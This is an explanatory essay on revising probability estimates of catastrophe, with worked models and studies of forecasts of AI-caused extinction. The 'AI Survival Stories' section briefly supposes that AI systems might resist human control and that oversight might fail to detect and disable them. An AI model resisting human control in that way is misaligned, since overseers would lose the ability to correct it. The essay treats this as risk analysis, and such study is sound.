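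Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction. This limit is a standard for decisions and doesn't make a catastrophe more probable, but it does determine how strong a reassuring argument has to be. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, meeting Price's limit requires the probability of catastrophe in that case, P(X|not A), to be below 1 in 10,000. An analyst who can't defend that figure needs a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions.

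## Revising the tail when a mechanism is discounted

Chau criticised people who doubt every proposed mechanism for AI extinction but still give it a probability of 1% or 5%. Whether they are being inconsistent depends on how they reached the number. A bottom-up estimate builds the total from the probabilities of separate mechanisms, while a top-down estimate takes it from a base rate. Doubting the mechanisms should lower a bottom-up estimate, but a top-down estimate may never have depended on them.

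A bottom-up estimate also needs an entry for the probability that the catastrophe happens in a way nobody has described. Much of the dispute over whether to shrink a tail when the mechanisms proposed for it look weak is about whether this entry should change along with the others.

### Ruled out or merely unsupported

Discounting a mechanism means giving it less credence than before. People do this either because there is evidence against the mechanism or because the evidence for it turns out to be weak, and they often use "debunked" for both cases.

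Suppose an analyst gives a mechanism a 1% chance, then reads an argument that raises it to 2%. If a mistake in the main calculation later invalidates the argument, the analyst should go back to 1%. Going lower requires evidence against the mechanism itself. For example, an experimental result that is a hundred times less likely if the mechanism works than if it doesn't would cut the 1% to about 0.01%.

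In the 1970s, molecular biologists warned publicly that newly created organisms might escape from their laboratories. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) quotes an account saying that the scariest scenarios then got the most publicity and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Anyone who had become more worried because of the publicity should have reversed that increase once they noticed that publicity isn't evidence. But noticing this gave them no reason to become less worried than they were before the debate began.

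Returning to the prior can still mean a large drop. If an argument raised the probability of a detailed story from 1 in 100,000 to 1%, rejecting the argument removes nearly all of that probability. Someone who first learned of the mechanism from the argument may also have no earlier estimate to return to. They then have to estimate how often proposals of that kind turn out to be right, which is a reference class problem.

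### Independent mechanisms

The simplest bottom-up model has mechanisms that operate independently. Suppose that three listed mechanisms each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that the unlisted remainder is 1%. The catastrophe stays away only if all four fail to happen, so the total is

1 − 0.98³ × 0.99 = 6.8%

If evidence rules out two of the listed mechanisms, the total falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 3.0%. If the two mechanisms are merely unsupported, and weak arguments had raised each from 1% to 2%, each goes back to 1% and the total falls only to 4.9%.

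The remainder stays at 1% throughout because the mechanisms are independent, so evidence about one doesn't change the probability of the others. But the remainder's share of the total grows from about a seventh to a third. If the analyst also rules out the last listed mechanism, the estimate consists entirely of the remainder, which is the number the analyst had the least evidence for.

### Mechanisms with a shared cause

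Mechanisms are often not independent. Several ways for a society to collapse might all depend on whether modern societies can recover from large shocks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is fragile in this sense. In a fragile world, each of four mechanisms, one of them unlisted, has an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a sturdy world none of them can. The total is

0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁴) = 7.6%

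and the unlisted mechanism's own chance is 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.0%.

Now suppose that research shows that two of the listed mechanisms won't cause a catastrophe. The revision takes two steps.

1. Update the chance that the world is fragile. In a fragile world, both mechanisms would fail with probability 0.7² = 49%, and in a sturdy world they were certain to fail. The chance of fragility falls from 10% to 0.049/(0.049 + 0.9) = 5.2%.
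2. Recalculate the total from the two mechanisms that remain, which is 0.052 × (1 − 0.7²) = 2.6%.

The probability of the unlisted mechanism falls from 3.0% to 1.5%, although there is no new direct evidence about it. This is the strongest argument for lowering the probability of the whole tail when particular mechanisms are discounted.

Discounting some mechanisms lowers the probability of the others only if the way they failed gives evidence about the shared cause. An inspector who finds two beams of an old house sound learns something about the builder and can worry less about the beams behind the plaster, but replacing those two beams without looking at them would make the house safer and teach him nothing about the rest. If governments block two of the four mechanisms, say by destroying the weapons involved, the chance of fragility stays at 10%.

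| | World is fragile | Unlisted mechanism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Evidence rules out two mechanisms | 5.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Governments block two mechanisms | 10% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Evidence rules out all three listed mechanisms | 3.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Many accounts of AI catastrophe similarly share the premise that AI systems will acquire goals that conflict with people's. With the numbers above, evidence that halves the odds of the shared cause would lower the total from 7.6% to 4.0%, while blocking a single route would lower it only to 6.6%. Evidence about the shared premise should therefore usually change anyone's estimate more than arguments about one route.

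### Rival mechanisms and the letter in the desk

Several mechanisms can operate at once in both of these models. In other cases at most one candidate can be right, as when someone looks for a lost object. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) asked people to imagine hunting for a letter. There is an 80% chance that it is in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. As the searcher opens the drawers one at a time and finds them empty, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it to be in the next drawer?

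If the initial chance is L and i of n drawers are empty, Bayes' rule gives

P(in the desk) = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

and dividing by the n − i unopened drawers gives the chance for the next one. There is an easier way to see it. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* adds two imaginary locked drawers to the desk to stand for everywhere else the letter could be. That makes ten equally likely places. After i empty drawers, 10 − i places remain, of which 8 − i are in the real desk.

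| Empty drawers | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

When a drawer turns out to be empty, the total probability falls, but each remaining possibility becomes more likely. The empty drawer's probability passes to them in proportion to their existing probabilities, so some goes to the other drawers and some to the locked ones. If the last drawer stands for a mechanism nobody has described, ruling out the seven described ones makes it more likely. Search-and-rescue teams must track the same two quantities. In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) explains that each member of the planning team assigns probabilities to the places where a lost person might be, including the possibility that the person is outside the search area.

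Falk and colleagues take a more dangerous version from a Graham Greene novel. A rich host invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel. Five contain a large cheque, he says, and the sixth a bomb, but the bomb may be a hoax. If there is a 50% chance that it is real, the first guest faces a 1 in 12 chance of being blown up. After five safe pulls, the chance that there was ever a bomb has dropped to 1 in 7, but the last guest faces all of it. (One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds are best then. Before anyone pulls, though, every place in the queue carries the same 1 in 12.)

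If someone starts out certain that a thing exists, failing to find it in one place doesn't lower their overall confidence. Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust he smashes makes him more confident that the pearl is in the next one. Likewise, a person who is certain that AI will end in disaster will respond to a refuted mechanism by moving its probability to the remaining ones.

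Ruling out some mechanisms raises the probability of their rivals much less when the catastrophe is unlikely to begin with. Suppose three mutually exclusive mechanisms have a probability of 2% each and the remainder has 1%, for a total of 7%. Ruling out two of them lowers the total to 3.1% and raises the third from 2% to only 2.1%, because nearly all of the freed probability goes to "no catastrophe". The result is almost the same as if the mechanisms were independent. An analyst can ignore the rise unless the total is large, or unless a disaster has already happened and the only question is what caused it.

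The same arithmetic applies to waiting. Falk and colleagues describe a bus stop where there is a 60% chance that a bus will come in the next half hour, and otherwise none will come at all. After 25 minutes without a bus, the chance that one will come has fallen to 20%, but the chance of one in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 20%. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, the chance for next year falls after every quiet year, because the rule has no deadline. Someone who thinks a catastrophe will happen by a certain date or not at all should respond to each quiet year by lowering the probability that it will ever happen and raising the probability that it will happen in the next year.

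None of Falk and colleagues' 61 students gave the right numbers for either kind of question. Only 12 recognized both that the chance for the desk falls and that the chance for the next drawer rises. Two thirds of the answers held constant a probability that should change. Some students said the chance for the desk stayed at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 percentage points for each empty one, so the chance for the desk fell to 70%, 40% and finally 10%.

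Both mistakes turn up in arguments about catastrophes. Some people keep the total constant whichever mechanisms are discounted, and others subtract a discounted mechanism's full share without recalculating the rest. Drawing the two locked drawers helped a lot. A third of a new group of 54 got the revised problem right, and in a larger survey 44% did so for the desk and 67% for the next drawer. But none of these 163 people could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure. People who see the point in one case evidently don't carry it over to the next, so it is safer to do the calculation each time.

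### When the total comes from a base rate

When an estimate comes from counting past failures, ruling out a mechanism should remove only the share of failures that mechanism caused. About 4% of the rocket flights that the Shuttle's safety officer studied had failed. Suppose, for illustration, that guidance faults caused a quarter of those failures. If engineers can prove that a new rocket's guidance won't fail, the estimate falls to about 3%. If they instead prove that lightning can't harm the rocket, and lightning caused none of the past failures, the estimate should stay at 4%.

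Now suppose investigators discover that guidance faults never caused any failures on any rocket, and that earlier reports had blamed guidance for failures caused by engine faults. Just as many flights failed, so the estimate stays at 4%, with engines accounting for more of it. The analyst has reason to lower the total only if the news shows that the present case differs from the past ones, not just that people had misunderstood the past ones.

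A proof that supervolcanoes can't wipe out humanity would not change the bound on natural extinction, because that bound depends only on how long humans have survived. Similarly, Freitas-Groff's rate for newly capable species counts extinctions however humans caused them, so refuting a story about engineered viruses would barely change it. An argument that AI systems, unlike early hunters, will want other species to survive would be a reason to lower the rate, because AI would then differ in a relevant way from other newly capable species.

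An extrapolated tail rests partly on recorded events and partly on assumptions about mechanisms. Recorded wars support the curve for war deaths up to tens of millions, however those wars escalated. Extending the curve further means assuming that something will keep multiplying the deaths. Suppose an analyst thinks that only nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or autonomous weapons could do that. Ruling out one of them doesn't change the record, but it weakens the case for extending the curve. The analyst should then lower the conditional probability that a war with 800 million battle deaths reaches 8 billion, but not the rate at which wars begin.

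### How people misjudge what a list leaves out

All of these calculations need a figure for the unlisted remainder, and people tend to make it too small. The experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein on a car that won't start measured how much too small. One group of 93 students saw a full diagram with six branches of causes plus "all other problems", and divided 100 failures among them. Other groups saw diagrams with three branches missing. If they had allowed properly for the missing branches, "all other problems" would have absorbed them. Slovic and colleagues give the results:

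| Group | Branches missing | Share due to "other" | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61% | 23% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The groups that saw the full diagram gave "other" 8% (students) and 6% (mechanics), so some of the missing probability did move to "other", but not much. The students moved 16% of it in one version and 28% in the other, while the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, but the mechanics still failed to move most of the missing probability.

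A second study bears most directly on catastrophes. People who saw a diagram shortened by removing a description also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start at all, although nothing about cars had changed.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events. Spelling out the cases a description covers, which psychologists call unpacking, usually makes the event seem more likely. Judged probabilities add up to about 100% when there are only two possibilities, but tend to total more than that when people judge three or more separately.

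Doctors do this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of them assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last 50%. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. They also gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from the physicians who saw the shorter list.

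In another test, 52 specialists each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. They add up to 164%, although they should total 100% because exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen.

These biases push an estimate of catastrophe in opposite directions. An analyst who judges many vivid mechanisms one at a time and combines the results will probably get a total that is too high. The total will probably be too low if the analyst considers a short list and adds a token amount for "other", and removing items from the list makes the underestimate worse. More detail doesn't always make an event seem more likely, however. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that it can make an event seem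 less likely, especially when people already had the details in mind, because the longer description is harder to take in.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into specific possibilities and comparing these at similar levels of detail, rather than weighing one specific diagnosis against everything else. For a catastrophe, that means breaking down "no catastrophe" and "catastrophe by another mechanism" in as much detail as the favoured mechanism.

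Past analyses are a better guide where they exist. In cases where Benjamin and colleagues found that the actual risk was three to ten times the known risk, causes that the analysts had missed or underrated accounted for between two thirds and nine tenths of the actual risk. A record of failures can also supply an estimate. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out that the chance of the next case being a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind has appeared exactly once. If six of 40 accidents had causes that occurred only once, there is about a 15% chance that the next accident will have a cause nobody has seen. Someone studying a catastrophe that has never happened could apply the same method to near misses.

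### Mechanisms nobody has thought of

Philosophers call the unlisted remainder the catch-all hypothesis. It makes Bayes' rule hard to apply even for someone free of psychological bias, because updating on evidence requires knowing how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis. One can at least estimate this for a listed mechanism, but nobody can say how probable today's evidence would be if the true mechanism were one that no one has described.

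In 1970, the philosopher of science Abner Shimony suggested leaving the catch-all without a definite number. Scientists can then compare their existing theories with one another, which is often all they need. That isn't enough for estimating the total probability of a catastrophe, which includes the catch-all. The three models above avoid the problem by assuming an answer. In the shared-cause model, for instance, the unlisted mechanism behaves just like the listed ones.

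When somebody describes a new mechanism, it is natural to take its probability out of the remainder and leave the total unchanged. Suppose the listed mechanisms come to 6% and the remainder to 1%. If the new mechanism seems to deserve 0.4%, the remainder drops to 0.6% and the total stays at 7%. On this view, the description of a new danger is not in itself a reason for alarm, because the remainder had already allowed for it. If evidence later rules the new mechanism out, the total should fall slightly, to about 6.6%, because part of the risk originally counted in the remainder has been eliminated.

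If a new mechanism warrants 3%, and that is more than the whole remainder reserved for unidentified mechanisms, the total has to rise and the old remainder was too small. Frequent discoveries of new mechanisms should also make the analyst suspect that more will follow, so the remainder may need to grow even though each discovery moves some probability out of it.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed, as a general rule, that people who become aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones the same. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that the new possibility can affect the old ones' relative probabilities. For example, an analyst might think that a nuclear war is twice as likely to start by accident as by design, because early-warning systems have produced several false alarms. A colleague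 then suggests that intruders in the computer network caused the alarms. Since the alarms were the analyst's reason for favouring accident, the ratio should now move closer to even.

Steele and Stefánsson's objection is convincing, so no formula can revise the tail automatically. Each time a new mechanism appears, the analyst has to check whether it explains evidence already used for something else.

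### When a failed search counts as evidence

If many capable people have looked for a convincing way that a catastrophe could happen and found none, that may be a reason to think there isn't one. Let p be the prior probability that a workable mechanism exists, and d the chance that the search would have found it if it did. After a failed search, the probability is

p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

which is the formula for the desk again, with d as the share of drawers opened. With a prior of 10%:

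| Chance that the search would have found it | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Unsupported and ruled-out mechanisms differ in degree. If one person thinks about a mechanism for an afternoon and finds that the support for it doesn't hold up, its probability stays near the prior. The mechanism is nearly ruled out if hundreds of specialists, with good instruments and a strong incentive to publish a positive result, have looked for support for decades and found none.

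Several things keep d low. The searchers may all look in the same place. If two independent searches each have a 50% chance of finding a real mechanism and both fail, the 10% falls to 2.7%, but if the second only repeats the first, it falls only to 5.3%. Those who do find something may keep quiet, which is likely for a new way to make a biological weapon. And some mechanisms may be impossible to describe in advance. A chess beginner who can't say how a grandmaster will beat them should still expect to lose, because that is how games between beginners and grandmasters usually end.

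The grandmaster comparison is useful only to someone who already has grounds to expect an AI system that outclasses people in this way and opposes them. Otherwise, "it would do something we can't foresee" could excuse any lack of evidence. For someone who has those grounds, being unable to describe the decisive move barely lowers the probability of catastrophe, but failing to find opposed goals in systems that researchers can test might lower it a good deal.

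### Why risks that are hard to analyse stay near their prior

Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, notes that people who study threats to human survival worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. He argues that this would be true even of perfectly rational people. Someone who first hears of a very plausible threat might think there is a 10% chance that it is a major one. There is then about a 90% chance that a much clearer understanding would make them less worried. They can reach that understanding for only some threats. They become less worried about most of those, while their worry about the threats they can't analyse stays the same.

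He illustrates this with two slot machines, each of which either always pays or never pays, with a 90% chance that it never does. The player can't see the payouts. One machine has a model number, so the player can ring the manufacturer, and will most likely learn that it never pays. The other has no markings, so its chance of paying stays at 10%. The player should then prefer the unmarked machine, even though both started with the same odds and the player has learned nothing new about the unmarked one.

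Climate researchers have tested models, measurements of past climates and precise concepts such as temperature. According to Garfinkel, researchers assessing the risk from AI have abstract arguments with ambiguous terms, loose analogies, and observations of systems that may differ greatly from later ones. Even if the danger is small, he finds it hard to see how anyone could become confident of that. He thinks someone can coherently worry more about AI than about other risks while expecting better-informed people to later judge that worry excessive.

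Garfinkel's argument depends heavily on the starting figure of 10%. A commenter on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* objected that for about 99% of the threats that make people think "maybe this could kill everyone", a closer look would lower the estimate to 1% or less. Even if the remaining 1% were certain to be fatal, the initial credence should be at most 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant 10% only for the most plausible threats, such as nuclear war, pandemics, misaligned AI and, in the 1960s, overpopulation. He would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations.

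That answer is fair, but the estimate still depends on a choice of reference class. Garfinkel himself says that some people seem to start near 50% for AI and wait for evidence to lower their estimate, while others, including him, start low and wait for evidence to raise it. If the evidence can't change either group's estimate much, they will continue to disagree.

Estimation error can also make hard-to-analyse risks rank too high. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* points out that when people compare rough estimates, the threats ranked highest tend to be ones that have been greatly overestimated. The remedy is to move each estimate towards the prior, and to move less reliable estimates further. Suppose that threats of some kind typically have a probability of 1 in 10,000, give or take a factor of ten, and that two studies of different threats each estimate 1 in 10.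 If the first study is accurate to within a factor of two, the central estimate for its threat should be about 1 in 18. If the second is accurate only to within a factor of a hundred, the central estimate for its threat should be about 1 in 2,500.

This is consistent with Garfinkel, whose 10% is a prior that already accounts for the weak evidence and so needs no further correction. A 10% that comes from a speculative chain of reasoning does need correcting, so an analyst should check which kind of number they have before leaving it alone because nobody has refuted it.

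### Listing ways to survive

If stories of disaster are so easy to dismiss as speculation, one can ask for stories of survival instead. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of meaningful control over one's own life, within a few thousand years. Humanity survives if one of the premises fails, and they describe four ways for that to happen:

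- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment.** Powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy people.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

A ban has to hold for thousands of years even though every country has a reason to break it. Alignment has to survive competition for resources and AI systems' possible resistance to human control. Oversight has to be almost perfect, but the people and tools that carry it out are fallible. The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 is evidence against a technical plateau in the near future, but weaker evidence against one over the next few thousand years.

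To get a total, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. They work through several imaginary readers:

| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
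| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

"AI Survival Stories" concludes that anyone who wants a total risk below 5% has to be very confident in particular survival stories. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance also needs to give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens.

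The exercise is useful because it shows that optimists rely on mechanisms too, and that they have often examined those mechanisms less closely than the ones they reject. But an incomplete list of ways to survive makes the estimated probability of catastrophe too high, whereas an incomplete list of ways for a catastrophe to happen makes it too low. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add "other survival stories", but leave the reader to do it. For the moderate optimist, a fifth story with a 50% chance would halve the estimate to 3%.

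The rule about weak support also applies to survival stories, so one that loses its support goes back to its prior, which may be well above zero. The method assumes disaster unless a survival story holds, so a reader who strikes out all four puts the probability of disaster at 100%, while one who strikes out every disaster story and forgets the remainder puts it at 0%. Both figures depend on what the reader assumes will happen if no story is convincing, rather than on the evidence.

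The number of stories matters too. With eight layers of safety at 50% each, the chance of destruction is 0.4% instead of 6%, so someone who divides up the same precautions more finely will look more optimistic. In principle the conditional probabilities take care of this, but people find them hard to judge. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Each layer works with probability 80% if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. Each layer then has a 50% chance on its own, but the chance that all four fail is

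0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ = 21%

which is more than three times the moderate optimist's figure. Once the first layer has failed, control is probably hard, and the second has only a 32% chance of working. This is the shared-cause model again, except that here a story that fails makes the others look worse and raises the total.

Listing both the ways a disaster could happen and the ways it could be survived helps an analyst find mistakes. Suppose the disaster scenarios, plus a generous allowance for unlisted ones, add up to a 5% chance of destruction, while the survival scenarios leave a 40% chance. Then at least one list has a large gap or a badly judged probability.

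### Which revision to make

The analyst first establishes where the total came from. If it came from separate mechanisms, the analyst then asks why the discounted one became less credible and how it relates to the others. The figures are from the worked examples above.

| What has happened | Total | Unlisted remainder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for a mechanism proves weak, and nobody has searched hard for better | Falls until the mechanism is back at its prior | Unchanged | 6.8% to 4.9% |
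| Evidence rules out an independent mechanism | Falls by about the mechanism's share | Unchanged | 6.8% to 3.0% |
| Evidence rules out a mechanism that shares a cause with others | Falls by more than its share | Falls | 7.6% to 2.6% |
| Someone blocks a mechanism, which reveals nothing about the shared cause | Falls by about its share | Unchanged | 7.6% to 5.1% |
| Evidence rules out one of several rivals, only one of which can be right | Falls by less than its share | Rises | 80% to 67% |
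| Total is a base rate, and the mechanism caused some past cases but can't operate in this one | Falls by its share of past cases | Unchanged | 4% to 3% |
| Total is a base rate, and the mechanism caused none of the past cases | Unchanged | Unchanged | 4% to 4% |
| Total is a base rate, and people had wrongly blamed the mechanism for past cases | Unchanged | May rise | 4% to 4% |
| A search with an even chance of finding any workable mechanism finds none | Falls by nearly half | Falls | 10% to 5.3% |

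## Expert estimates, and when to give a range instead of one number

Several of the calculations so far need a number that can't be found in any record, such as the chance that a reassuring argument is wrong or the size of the unlisted remainder. Analysts often ask experts to estimate it. Experts may understand causes that outsiders don't, and they can weigh details that no formula covers, such as how close a past crisis came to war.

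An expert's opinion is evidence about a risk only if the expert would probably have said something else had the risk been different. Suppose 80% of the researchers in a field would call a risk serious if it were, and 60% would call it serious even if it weren't, because worried people are more likely to join the field. An alarmed researcher's testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.60, or about 1.3, compared with 4 for the witness in the taxicab problem. If a hundred researchers read the same papers and joined for the same reasons, their combined testimony may be only slightly stronger evidence than one researcher's.

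Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They found no single best method, but recommended wider use of structured elicitation, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts estimate privately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. A formal model still requires judgement. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza experiments, and their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

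### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. About half were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. The others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting short-run geopolitical questions.

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the economist who led the study, describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. The organisers had spent about six months defining the outcomes, because earlier surveys used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

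The tournament's organisers set aside money for accurate short-run forecasts, but nobody can pay a forecaster for correctly predicting extinction. On the long-run questions, they instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. In a separate test with 1,500 members of the public, this method improved accuracy about as much as paying people for correct forecasts. However, the tournament's headline figures come from an unrewarded question that asked participants what they themselves believed.

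These are the median answers for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| The same, caused by AI | 2% | 12% |

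The two groups agree on the probability of natural extinction, where they could start from records of asteroid impacts and similar events. This makes it unlikely that experts exaggerate every small probability. Their shared estimate is about a tenth of what Gamma–Poisson updating gives from 200,000 years of human survival alone. The lower figure is reasonable because scientists know much more about natural hazards than that humans have survived them.

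The medians don't show how widely people within each group disagreed. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. So at least a quarter of the AI experts thought extinction was less likely than the typical superforecaster did.

People who worried about one threat also tended to worry about the others. They may believe that the whole world is fragile, as in the shared-cause model, or they may be more prone to worry by temperament. Karger told 80,000 Hours that it isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

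### How little the debate changed

At the start, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.5% and the AI experts at 6%. After four months, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' number was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, so this modest convergence is hard to interpret.

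The original report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), describes the convergence as minimal. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) suggest that when people face little risk of an embarrassing result, they look for evidence that confirms their views. The researchers also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were.

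That explanation fits, but reasonable people would also keep roughly the same views if the evidence were weak. If neither side has an argument with a likelihood ratio far from 1, four months of discussion shouldn't change their views much.

A follow-up study in 2023 selected eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people for their disagreement about AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the sceptics' probability of an existential catastrophe as 0.1% and the concerned group's as 25%, a 250-fold difference. The concerned group gave weight to cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The two groups therefore disagreed largely about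 which reference class to use and how much to allow for model error.

The organisers also asked about the next 1,000 years and included outcomes short of extinction in which AI at least halves the population and makes life much worse. For this question, the sceptics said 30% and the concerned group 40%, so much of the 250-fold difference evidently depends on the date and the definition.

### The 2025 check

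By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

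On each of four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65, but the benchmarks largely measure the same thing, so the real factor is probably closer to 3. Anyone who accepted the 0.38% estimate because superforecasters expected slow progress now has a reason to raise it. But these results provide no evidence about whether a highly capable system would kill everyone.

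Across all the subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the scores so far don't show whose extinction estimates to trust.

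In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with 339 experts. Unlike a single tournament, repeated surveys of the same people should show how their views change as AI advances, though no panel can score a forecast of extinction.

### Whether scoring can detect an inflated tail

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that a forecast can pass ordinary tests of calibration and still be unreliable about extreme outcomes.

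Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks is undetectable in practice. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer different questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A common rule scores each forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they assigned to what actually happened. With this rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

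That claim is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. If every question concerns an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. The rule of three gives a simpler test. Someone who assigns 1% to each of 300 unrelated events is probably overestimating if none of them happens. A tournament could include that many rare but checkable events. Applying the result to extinction would still mean extrapolating, but we would know something about the forecasters' skill with small probabilities.

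### How the question changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The organisers then asked the same group again, this time giving examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and requesting answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

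The public's second set of answers isn't necessarily better. The superforecasters and experts agreed on about 1 in 25,000 for natural causes alone, which is 600 times the public's second figure for all causes. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" and picked whichever number seemed to mean that.

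Asking for a percentage can push answers up in the same way, because people rarely give one below 1%. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

Reference points can also help. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karger asked the host to estimate an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one example, and at the time nobody had tested superforecasters or experts in both formats. Those groups are more used to small probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Even a hundredfold reduction would lower the superforecasters' 0.38% only to about 1 in 26,000.

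Until someone runs that test, an analyst who asks experts for small probabilities should use both formats and include some rare events with known frequencies. If the answers differ greatly between formats, they depend partly on how the questions were asked.

### Averaging across orders of magnitude

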